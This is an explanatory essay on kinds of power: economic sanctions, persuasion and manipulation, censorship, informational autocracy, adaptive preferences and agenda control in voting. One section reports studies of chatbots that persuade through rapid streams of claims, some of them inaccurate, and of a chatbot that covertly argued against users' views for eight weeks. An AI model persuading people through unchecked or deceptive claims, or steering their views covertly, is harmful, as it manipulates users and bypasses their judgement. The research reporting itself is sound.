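Economic sanctions succeed much less often than Suez might suggest. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. The second edition found 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or roughly a third. The third edition covered 174 cases and found a similar rate.

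Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigerian troops overran Biafra, which had held out through a blockade and famine |
| The target made no real concession | 8 | The United States did not change its policy on Israel after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 |
| The dispute was purely commercial | 6 | The United States and Chile disagreed about the price of copper |
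| The evidence does not settle it | 3 | The Dutch gave up Indonesia when they faced both a losing war and a threat to American aid |
| Sanctions worked | 5 | Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem |

Pape also removed 30 unsuitable or duplicate cases from the full list, which left five successes in 85, or 6 per cent. His criticism of cases such as Biafra is convincing, since a government that fights until its army collapses has not given in to sanctions. But he re-examined only the claimed successes, so he could not find successes that the original study had wrongly counted as failures. He also put Suez among the 18 cases decided by force, though it is doubtful that force decided the withdrawal. Elliott challenged his recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

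Pape excluded trade disputes because he wanted to know whether sanctions could achieve the kinds of aims states go to war for. China's rare-earth controls would not count as sanctions under this rule, however much the United States conceded. The rule suits his question, but a state that can make another change its tariffs also has power over it. Baldwin thought the two sides in the sanctions debate were talking about different things. A low success rate matters to someone asking whether sanctions usually work, but a government may still reasonably choose them if war would cost far more and doing nothing would achieve less.

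*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest sanctions database, a newer one with 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023, about 600 of them in force in 2023. The paper concludes that sanctions can do great economic damage without changing a government's policy. Because the database lists sanctions that governments decided to impose, it probably misses successes in which the target gave in to a threat. The study of resistance campaigns probably had the opposite bias and missed failures.

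### When non-violent pressure works

The amount of economic damage is a poor guide to whether a target will yield. Pape found eight cases in which sanctions cost the target at least 4.6 per cent of its national income. The only clear success was India's partial closure of its border with Nepal, and even there a domestic democracy movement contributed much to the outcome. Iraq lost 48 per cent of its income for more than five years in the 1990s without giving in, while Canada reversed its decision on the embassy at negligible cost.

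The size of the demand matters more. Pape suggests that sanctions work best when the demand is minor and does not affect the target country's territory, security or wealth, or its rulers' hold on power. Britain's withdrawal from Suez was a larger concession than moving an embassy, but by December the cease-fire had ended Britain's attempt to retake the canal. Keeping troops there would have gained Britain little and put the pound at risk.

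A target is also more likely to yield if it cannot replace in time what it has lost. Macmillan needed a loan before 4 December and had nowhere else to get one. During both world wars, by contrast, Britain had time to ration food and reorganise its production and distribution, and enemy blockades failed to starve the country into surrender.

The losses also have to reach people the rulers need. Under sanctions, Rhodesia's white minority government let black incomes fall while white living standards rose. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions hurt white business owners, and many began to support the movement against apartheid. Yielding must also bring relief, as it did when Humphrey offered the loan on the day Britain promised to withdraw. A government that expects the pressure to continue whatever it does has little reason to comply.

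Non-violent pressure is strongest when it withholds something the target cannot get back by force. A strike by skilled workers is harder to break than a demonstration, which police can clear, perhaps at no loss to the government. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China against the coronavirus, and it closed all but three of the crossings. The police could have arrested the strikers, but the hospitals would still have been short of nurses.

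## Power through what people believe and want

The hospital workers in Hong Kong told the government exactly what they wanted. People who try to shape what others believe often say less about their aims, because targets who learn who gave them false information will stop relying on it. But some kinds of influence succeed even when the target knows exactly how they work.

### Four ways to keep a family off the beach

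Suppose the beach-front owners want one family to stay away, and a laboratory tests the water thirty times each summer. If sewage has reached the beach, the owners can show the family the results. If only three tests found dirty water, they can show those three and leave out the other twenty-seven. They can also invent a bad result. Or they can print a true statistic, a one-in-a-million risk of serious infection, under a photograph of a child in intensive care, expecting the parents to remember the picture and forget the number.

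The owners exercise power in all four cases by Dahl's definition, because the family would otherwise have gone swimming. It is doubtful whether the honest warning should count, since it is a form of rational persuasion. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes was inclined to say both that rational persuasion is power, because the persuader changes what the other person does, and that it isn't, because the change comes only from reasons that she accepts for herself.

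If the owners report results honestly, they can keep the family away only when the water is dirty. If they report only the bad results, they need at least a few bad days, and if they invent results, they can keep the family away whenever they like. An honest speaker can still have a great deal of power over people who have nobody else to ask. For example, if only one engineer knows that a bridge is unsafe, she decides whether anyone else finds out, even if she never tells a lie.

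Whether the owners manipulate the family is a separate question. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. By these definitions, the honest warning is persuasion and the invented result is manipulation. The three real results and the photograph are harder to classify, because the parents can inspect them and none of them is false. Philosophers have proposed several other definitions, but each fits at least one case poorly.

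| What makes an influence manipulative | A hard case |
|---|---|
| It bypasses the target's reasoning | The false map: the family reasons perfectly well, from a false premise |
| It is hidden from the target | A father sulks until his son breaks off an engagement, and the son knows exactly what he is up to |
| It puts pressure on the target that falls short of coercion | The false map again, which puts no pressure on anyone |
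| It leads the target into what the influencer himself regards as a mistaken belief, desire or feeling | A doctor frightens a smoker with a gruesome photograph because he thinks the man is not frightened enough |
| The influencer does not care whether the target sees good reasons | A canvasser on commission gives accurate reasons, but only because they work |

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend the definition based on hiddenness, Robert Noggle the one based on mistakes, and Michael Klenk the one based on not caring. Noggle's definition fits the beach example best. It covers the false map, the invented result and, if the owners know that the risk does not justify the fear, the photograph. Under his definition, the doctor is not manipulating anyone. That may be right, although a smoker who had asked for the plain facts could fairly complain.

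The definition of manipulation given at the start, influence that bypasses or corrupts someone's judgement, leads to much the same answers. Presenting the three selected results is manipulative if the owners let the family think there were no others. A family that knows the owners picked the worst days can allow for that, but allowing for selection doesn't always protect people from it.

### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

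In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

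With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. For a flagged defendant, Bayes's rule gives

P(guilty | flagged) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

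which is just enough, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows that half of them are innocent, but she does not know which half.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's | 60 | 30 | 70 |

As the last column shows, the judge reaches 70 correct verdicts with the prosecutor's evidence, the same number she would have reached with no evidence. The evidence is genuine and she uses it perfectly, but the prosecutor has designed it so that only he benefits.

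He cannot get more than 60 convictions. A rational judge's estimates of the probability of guilt have to average out to the 0.3 she started with, and they already do when 60 defendants are at 0.5 and 40 are at zero. If the test flagged one more innocent person, a flagged defendant would be guilty with probability 30/61, slightly under a half, and the judge would acquit everyone.

This works because the prosecutor loses nothing when the judge becomes certain that a man is innocent, since she was going to acquit him anyway. The prosecutor can therefore choose a test that makes her certain about 40 defendants and, in exchange, leaves her in doubt about the other 60. If the judge already convicted by default, the prosecutor would do best to investigate nothing. He would also gain nothing from a test if her response were proportional to her belief in a defendant's guilt. For instance, if she fined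 each defendant 1,000 times the probability of his guilt, the average fine would be 300 whatever test the prosecutor chose.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of them fragile. The prosecutor has to know what the judge believes beforehand, and *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines one who doesn't. If the judge starts at 0.25, the same test raises her belief in guilt only to about 0.44, and the prosecutor gets no convictions. He also has to know how sure she must be to convict. Robertson considers a loss-averse judge, who gives losses more weight than equal gains, and finds that a prosecutor who underestimates her loss aversion cannot persuade her. A cautious prosecutor would therefore leave a margin. If he flagged only 20 innocent people, he would bring the judge to 0.6 and get 50 convictions, still far more than he would get by revealing the truth.

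The prosecutor also benefits from some limit on his ability to tamper with the result. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the sender can sometimes replace the official report with any message he likes, and the receiver cannot tell when he has. If the prosecutor could do this in one case in ten, a defendant flagged under the original test would be guilty with probability 0.47, and the judge would acquit. He could persuade her to convict again by making the official test stricter, and would still get 60 convictions. But if he could tamper in more than three cases in seven, she would acquit even if the official test were perfect.

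The prosecutor can do this without binding himself by a promise. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. A prosecutor who does not want to disclose something can avoid finding it out. A law that forces people to publish all their results therefore gives limited protection against someone who chooses what to study, such as a lobbying group that funds research for politicians to read. A second investigator would help more. If the defence could run its own accurate test on the 60 flagged defendants, 30 of them would go free.

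People can have considerable power over what others believe without manipulating them. The prosecutor has a lot of power over the judge's verdicts by Dahl's measure, since his test raises the chance of a conviction from 0 to 0.6. But he hides nothing, states nothing false and exploits no weakness in her reasoning, so he could count as a manipulator under only one of the definitions above, Klenk's.

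### Access to uncensored news in China

Real audiences often ignore evidence they could easily get, unlike the judge in the model, who studies all the evidence that reaches her. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested this with students in Beijing, where the Great Firewall blocks sites such as the BBC and *The New York Times*.

Chen and Yang randomly assigned 1,800 students to keep using the censored internet or to receive 18 months' free use of a tool that bypasses the firewall and normally costs $25 a month. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives the number of students as roughly 1,400. Some of the students with the tool were also encouraged to read foreign news for four months. They received newsletters about blocked sites for two months and were then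 offered four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for an answer that a student could find within minutes on the front page of the *Times*'s Chinese edition.

Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and fewer than 5 per cent of those without the encouragement used it to read foreign news. The encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the *Times*'s Chinese site to an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the quizzes stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to continue.

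Reading uncensored material changed the students' views. According to SCCEI, their trust in the government was 21.3 per cent lower than that of students without uncensored access, and they were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy in forecasts that Chen and Yang paid them to get right. On a ranking that combined knowledge, attitudes and plans, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. But the students became no more likely to protest.

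Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains why so few students looked for foreign news. One reason is that 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used the tool for pornography at least once, although they knew that it logged their browsing. This is weak evidence, since a student may worry more about a record of reading foreign news than a record of viewing pornography. Students also kept reading when nobody was paying them, which is more convincing. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how valuable the blocked sites were to them.

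The firewall is force in the sense used here, because it removes an option. But most of these students did not use a free way around it when they were offered one, so the firewall explains only part of what they didn't know. News also spread slowly. When an active reader knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used these figures to simulate the whole student population. In their simulation, giving many more students free access would leave most of them uninformed, while giving all of them access and encouragement would inform nearly everyone. They assumed that the government would not intervene, which is doubtful.

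### Rulers who replaced terror with public relations

Many twentieth-century dictators wanted people to know about their violence. General Franco of Spain had a special sentence, *garrote y prensa*, for prisoners whose strangling he wanted the newspapers to cover. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that a different kind of ruler has become common, one who stays in power by convincing most people that he is competent. Their examples include Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, Alberto Fujimori's Peru and Vladimir Putin's Russia.

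In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) assume that an informed elite can see when a ruler is incompetent, while the general public has to judge him by its living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite can tell it through independent media. To stay in office, the ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite, or equipping the police to put down revolts. Visible brutality has a further drawback, because it makes him look incompetent.

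A dataset of leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years suggests that such rulers have become less violent. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62 per cent had more than ten political killings a year on average, compared with 28 per cent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent for leaders who started in the 1970s to 16 per cent for those who started in the 2000s. The real fall may be larger, because human rights groups now watch dictators more closely, which should make recent rulers look worse.

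After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Lee Kuan Yew told China's premier how he had dealt with communist students who occupied schools in Singapore. He had cordoned off the buildings, shut off the water and electricity, and told the parents that dysentery was about to spread, and the students went home.

The data show that killing declined, but not that propaganda replaced it. Rising education levels and lower tolerance of massacres among foreign governments and investors could also explain the decline. Opinion polls provide better evidence. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government, while in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical and to know more about censorship. This is what one would expect if authoritarian rulers were fooling mainly the less informed.

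Rulers also still use fear. Human rights groups or other sources accused 74 per cent of the leaders who started in the 2000s of torturing dissidents, compared with 96 per cent of those who started in the 1980s. Raúl Castro of Cuba held dissidents for a few days, long enough to frighten them without attracting attention, whereas his brother Fidel had held some for over ten years. Many people, however, support such a ruler because they think he has done a good job, and have never considered opposing him. A sceptic could say that these rulers have simply learned to frighten people less conspicuously, but that explains this support less well than it explains the control of dissidents.

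### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can influence people by giving them more information than they can check, rather than by withholding it as a censor does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who tried to change their minds, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

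Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they stood to win £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, they moved opinion by 9.7 points. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

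The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

In one sense this is persuasion by reasons. *Just the Facts* (2026) found something similar with chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. They were much less persuasive when they had to argue without evidence, but not detectably less persuasive when told only to supply facts and counterarguments. But inaccurate claims in Hackenburg's experiments were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had. Someone who receives more than two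 claims a minute cannot check them in practice. An operator who knows this and does not care whether the claims are true is manipulating people by Klenk's definition, and probably by Noggle's as well.

In a second experiment, one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot shifted people's attitudes more than ten times as much as eight weeks of secret persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and the other two had an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguing shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question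 about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The two studies agree about what happens once a conversation on the subject is under way, but they differ in how people get into one. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to discuss the policy, and everyone in the 21-point condition also had the conversation. The secret chatbot had to wait for its user to bring the matter up. Secrecy does have an advantage, because, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, people are less easily persuaded when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. But an open persuader can keep the conversation on taxes for a quarter of an hour, which would give a hidden one away.

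Political campaigns face the same difficulty. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at a Democratic firm reports that the firm sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If each text had gone to a different voter and every conversation had worked as well as in the experiments, the average shift among the voters texted would have been about 0.15 points. Much of that would also have faded. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 and that the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

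Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI has shown in studies has not carried over to the real world. The American midterm elections in November 2026 seem to support him. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, sponsors spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with an AI were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so the election is better evidence about how well fake videos persuade people than about how well chatbots do.

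For now, the power to persuade by chatbot belongs mostly to whoever can get people to talk to one. Even a shift of one percentage point would matter in a close election if a company could produce it among all its users. Such a shift would be easier to produce on questions people already ask chatbots.

### Grievances that never arise

Persuaders usually want to change a particular opinion, but Lukes was interested in how power shapes what people notice, believe and want more generally. Dahl had studied power by looking at who wins open disputes, and Bachrach and Baratz had added the power to keep a dispute from coming to a decision. Lukes argued that the most effective power shapes people's perceptions and desires so that they accept their place as natural or beyond change, and never form a grievance.

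One of his main examples came from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay to U.S. Steel, which had built Gary and dominated its economy. For years the company hardly had to argue against regulation, because few people in Gary proposed any. The case shows that a company can get its way merely by being present. It shows less clearly that the company changed what people wanted, since many may have wanted clean air and kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

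In 1974, Lukes defined power as affecting someone in a way contrary to their interests. To argue that people who say they are content are under someone's power, an analyst has to claim that their real interests differ from what they say they want. Critics such as the political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that this lets analysts substitute their own values for other people's. A Marxist can say that a contented worker has been misled, a free-market economist can say the same of a contented trade unionist, and neither claim can be disproved.

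Lukes first replied that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were relatively free of the power in question, and that we can sometimes observe what they would choose. For example, some low-caste Indians have adopted higher-caste customs when they saw a chance to rise, and others have converted in large numbers to religions that reject caste. This suggests that they did not fully accept the caste system, even if they seemed to in ordinary times.

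The Beijing experiment is close to the test that Lukes had in mind, because it temporarily lifted one source of control. Some students who had shown no interest in foreign news turned out to value it once they tried it. But about three-quarters of the newly exposed students did not pay to continue. Perhaps they had never wanted such news, or perhaps four months could not undo twenty years of schooling. The students who did pay had spent months reading *The New York Times*, which also influences its readers, so their choice was not free of influence either.

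In the second edition of his book, in 2005, Lukes accepted that power can serve people's interests as well as harm them, and that his earlier definition had described only domination. He also stopped looking for a single correct account of real interests. An analyst might use material welfare, or the basic capabilities that anyone needs to live a decent life, but has to defend the choice. Lukes added that an analyst can say people have been misled without having special access to the truth, as long as there is a truth for them to be wrong about.

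This reply works well when power depends on false beliefs. Families who avoid a clean beach because of a rumour that it is dirty are mistaken by their own standards, so nobody has to tell them what to value. The reply works less well when people have learned to want little. The economist Amartya Sen described a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health but hardly any of the widows did. The widows were probably no healthier. A doctor could have shown they were wrong about their health, but not that they ought to have expected more from life.

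People's wants can adapt to their circumstances without anyone having shaped them. Jon Elster objected in 1983 that rulers may benefit from their subjects' resignation without having caused it. People often stop wanting what they cannot get, like the fox in the fable who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Lukes did not require power to be deliberate, so he could still count the effects of a company like U.S. Steel as power. But he needs some evidence that people would have wanted more if the powerful had acted differently.

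The political scientist James Scott thought that such deep acceptance was rarer than it looks. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he collected examples of slaves, serfs and low-caste labourers who flattered their masters in public and mocked them in private. Lukes answered that some people can be pretending while others have truly accepted their position, and that the same person may do both. The difference shows when the pressure ends. Havel's greengrocer, who never believed the slogan in his window, would take it down as soon as his superiors stopped caring, while a believer would leave it up.

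## Power through rules of procedure

A committee chair can get her way without changing what any member believes or wants. If she decides which proposals the members vote on, in what order, and what happens if they reject everything, she can sometimes secure a result that most of them would have rejected in a direct vote against another option. Members who check the rules and the vote count can still find nothing irregular.

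### Keeping a question from coming up

Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of limiting decisions to safe questions by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. This keeps disputes from coming to a decision. In one of their examples, a professor means to attack a long-standing university policy at the next staff meeting but says nothing, perhaps because he is afraid of looking disloyal or expects to stand alone. Someone who read the minutes would conclude that everyone was content with the policy, because his objection would not appear in them.

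A politics textbook from SLCC Pressbooks points out that open decisions are easy to observe, but a researcher who looks only at them will miss subtler forms of power. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz confused covert control with a general bias in a community's way of doing things. If a professor keeps quiet at a meeting because his dean has warned him off, the dean has used power over him. But perhaps nobody has used power over him if he keeps quiet because meetings always end at five and new business comes last.

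This is a good objection to calling every silence an exercise of power, but it matters less where the procedure is formal. When a chair rules a motion out of order or a committee never reports a bill, there is a record of it. One can then ask what the same people, with the same wishes, would have decided under a different procedure.

### The order of votes

Suppose a committee has three voting members and must choose between A, B and C. The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In a vote between A and B, A wins by two to one because the first and third members prefer it. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, there is another that two of the three members prefer.

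The chair has no vote, but she decides which two options the members compare first. The winner then meets the remaining option.

| Result the chair wants | First vote | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | B against C: B wins | B against A: A wins |
| B | A against C: C wins | C against B: B wins |
| C | A against B: A wins | A against C: C wins |

In each case she holds her favourite back until the one option that could beat it has lost.

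Members who look ahead can upset this. Suppose the chair wants A and starts with B against C. The second member likes B best, but she can see that B would then lose to A, which she likes least. If she votes for C instead, C wins the first round and then beats A. A chair who expects all three members to look ahead can still get A by starting with A against C. The third member likes C best, but he knows that C would then lose to B, his last choice, so he votes for A, which wins and then beats B. The chair can still get any of the three results when members look ahead, but she needs a different order for each.

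This power depends on the cycle. If members vote for what they prefer, an option that beats each of the others wins in whatever order the chair takes the pairs. Cycles are fairly rare in small cases. If each of three members were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle.

### McKelvey's theorem

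Cycles become much more common when proposals can vary in more than one respect. Suppose Ines, Tom and Wen set a town's spending on roads and schools. Ines would ideally spend 5 million on roads and 5 million on schools, Tom 15 and 5, and Wen 10 and 14. Each member prefers whichever plan lies closer to his or her ideal on a graph with roads on one axis and schools on the other. They start from a compromise of 10 and 8, and the chair proposes three changes in turn.

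| Plan (roads, schools) | Distance from Ines's ideal | From Tom's | From Wen's | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | Starting point |
| 10, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | Ines and Tom |
| 3, 9 | 4.5 | 12.6 | 8.6 | Ines and Wen |
| 17, 17 | 17.0 | 12.2 | 7.6 | Tom and Wen |

Each plan beats the one before it by two votes to one, yet all three members prefer the original plan to the final one.

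The American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that, under majority rule, a series of votes can generally lead from almost any plan to almost any other. Someone who controls the agenda can therefore take a committee almost anywhere, even to plans that everyone likes less than some alternative. The proof requires only the weak assumptions that small changes in a plan make only small differences to how much a member likes it, and that no two members have preferences that coincide in the neighbourhood of a plan. There are rare exceptions, such as when members' ideals balance exactly around a central point.

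A chair can use the theorem to control a real assembly only if she knows what every member wants, the members don't look ahead, and nobody else may make a proposal. After her first or second change, Tom and Wen could see what outcome she was aiming for.

The arrangement of members' views also limits the chair's power. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that it is much easier to move a committee towards the middle of its members' views than away from it. Their measure is the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line that has at least half the members on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other. A single vote can increase the outcome's distance from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's width. For Ines, Tom and Wen the yolk is almost 6 wide, which is why three votes were enough. In a large assembly with varied views the yolk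 is usually small, so a chair would need a long and conspicuous series of votes to reach an extreme plan.

Many assemblies vote on one question at a time, a practice the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle analysed in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979). In a vote on roads alone, 10 wins, because Wen's figure lies between the other two. In a vote on schools alone, 5 wins, because both Ines and Tom want it. The committee ends at 10 and 5 in whatever order the chair takes the proposals, as long as nobody's wishes about roads depend on the figure for schools. But Wen ends up 9 away from her ideal and would do better under the original compromise, so a rule that takes power from the chair can give some of it to whoever wrote the rule.

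### Take it or leave it

A proposer can get her way without a voting cycle if voters cannot amend her proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants as much money as she can get and proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level already set by law.

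Suppose the resident with the deciding vote wants spending of 100 and minds overspending as much as underspending. The fallback of 40 is 60 too low for her and a budget of 160 is 60 too high, so she dislikes the two equally and will accept any budget between them. The official can therefore obtain 160, or slightly less to be sure of her vote.

| Fallback | Most the official can obtain |
|---|---|
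| 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 |

With a fallback of 100, the official gains nothing from controlling the proposal. The lower the fallback, the more the resident ends up spending, so a legislature that cut the fallback to save money might increase spending instead. The figure of 160 applies only if she minds underspending and overspending equally. If she minded each unit of underspending twice as much as each unit of overspending, perhaps because her children's school would close, she would accept up to 220.

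The official need not threaten anybody. She did not choose the fallback and may sincerely regret what would happen if the vote failed. But she could have proposed 100, and the resident gets 160 only because the official alone decides what goes on the ballot. *When Voters Make Laws* (Garrett and McCubbins) describes voters in the same position, who must either accept a particular bond measure or live with overcrowded schools or hospitals, and cannot change the measure to bring it closer to what they want.

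### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test of the model because local officials proposed school budgets, residents voted on them, and the state constitution set the fallback budget that applied if residents voted no. In many districts the fallback was too low to run the schools, and some districts closed their schools for several months after residents rejected the proposed budget.

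In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) examined 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. The average first proposal was $957 per student. They estimated that schools needed at least about $211 per student to stay open. They also estimated that officials in districts with a fallback just below that level proposed about 14 per cent more than officials in districts just above it, other things being equal.

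Officials drew part of their power from a mistake by voters. State aid, which averaged $229 per student, would arrive whether or not the budget passed, but residents voted as if it did not exist. They therefore underestimated how much money schools would have if the budget failed. With the aid included, nearly every district would have been above the level at which schools had to close. Ladha and colleagues estimated that the aid raised proposed spending by about 30 per cent, because officials could add it to what residents were already willing to pay.

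The officials could also hold another vote if residents rejected a budget. Residents passed 69 of the 111 budgets at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Of the 42 districts that held a second vote, 16 proposed the same budget again and 3 asked for more, although in theory an official should start high and come down after each defeat. Only 10 cut the figure by more than 2 per cent. Repeat votes may have worked partly because different people turned up. In a Michigan district that Ladha and colleagues mention, residents rejected a budget and then passed the same one when more women with school-age children voted.

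A later change in the law provides stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, because districts with low fallbacks may also have differed in other ways. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending, in dollars, if residents rejected its proposed budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback to win approval for large budgets. Officials still wrote the proposals, but voters had less reason to fear rejecting them.

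### The flying club

The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and composition of its fleet. They designed an agenda to get the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that one can sometimes control a group's decision through the agenda alone, although they did not yet know in what range of circumstances.

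Their kind of agenda divides the options into groups and has members choose between the groups. This can defeat even an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose fifteen members can buy all small planes, all large planes or a mixture. Six like small planes best and large ones least. Five have the opposite ranking. The other four like the mixture best and large planes second. The mixture would beat all small planes by 9 to 6, and all large planes by 10 to 5.

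Members first vote on whether the fleet should be uniform or mixed. If each member votes for the option that includes their favourite fleet, "uniform" wins by 11 to 4. They then vote on whether the uniform fleet should have small or large planes, and large wins by 9 to 6. Both questions sound natural, and a chair who wanted large planes gets them. The method fails if members vote mainly to avoid their worst option, because those who prefer small planes would then choose "mixed" in the first vote. The designer of the agenda has to guess how members will vote as well as what they want.

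A single club meeting cannot show how reliable such methods are. Plott and Merlob ran a controlled test with groups of ten students at the California Institute of Technology in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (2017). Each group repeatedly chose one of fifteen options, labelled A to O, and each student's pay depended on which option won. Everyone earned least under O, but otherwise their interests conflicted. If all ten had voted together under majority rule, A should have won.

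The designer could only split the ten students into two subcommittees of five and divide the options between them. He could not change the options or what each option paid. Each subcommittee picked one option by majority vote, and then all ten students chose between the two picks. When the designer wanted B, for example, he sent A to a subcommittee in which most members preferred G. G won there, B won in the other subcommittee, and B then beat G in the full vote.

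The group chose the designer's target in 27 of 30 trials, whereas random choice would have produced it in about two. In all three failures, a subcommittee had picked an option the designer did not expect. Almost 95 per cent of votes on motions were for the option the voter preferred, so hardly anyone was voting strategically.

In a second set of sessions, the designer did not change the subcommittees and chose only who chaired them. Only the chair could second a motion, so she could block any change she disliked, but she could not always get members to move to the option she liked best. This method worked less well, producing the target in 10 of 30 trials, close to the 12 that Plott and Merlob had predicted.

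In a questionnaire afterwards, 80 per cent of the students in sessions without powerful chairs thought that the results accurately reflected the group's preferences, and 55 per cent thought the procedure fair. In sessions with powerful chairs, the figures were 25 and 15 per cent. The students objected to the chairs' power, which they could see, even though it produced the designer's choice much less often than the committee assignments that most of them accepted.

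The experiment favoured the designer in some ways. The students could not talk to each other, and nobody told them that he had a target. Members of a real club would talk, and some might wonder why A never reached the final vote. But real organisers also know a good deal about what their colleagues want, and few committees ask why particular people were put on a subcommittee.

### Bribes that cost almost nothing

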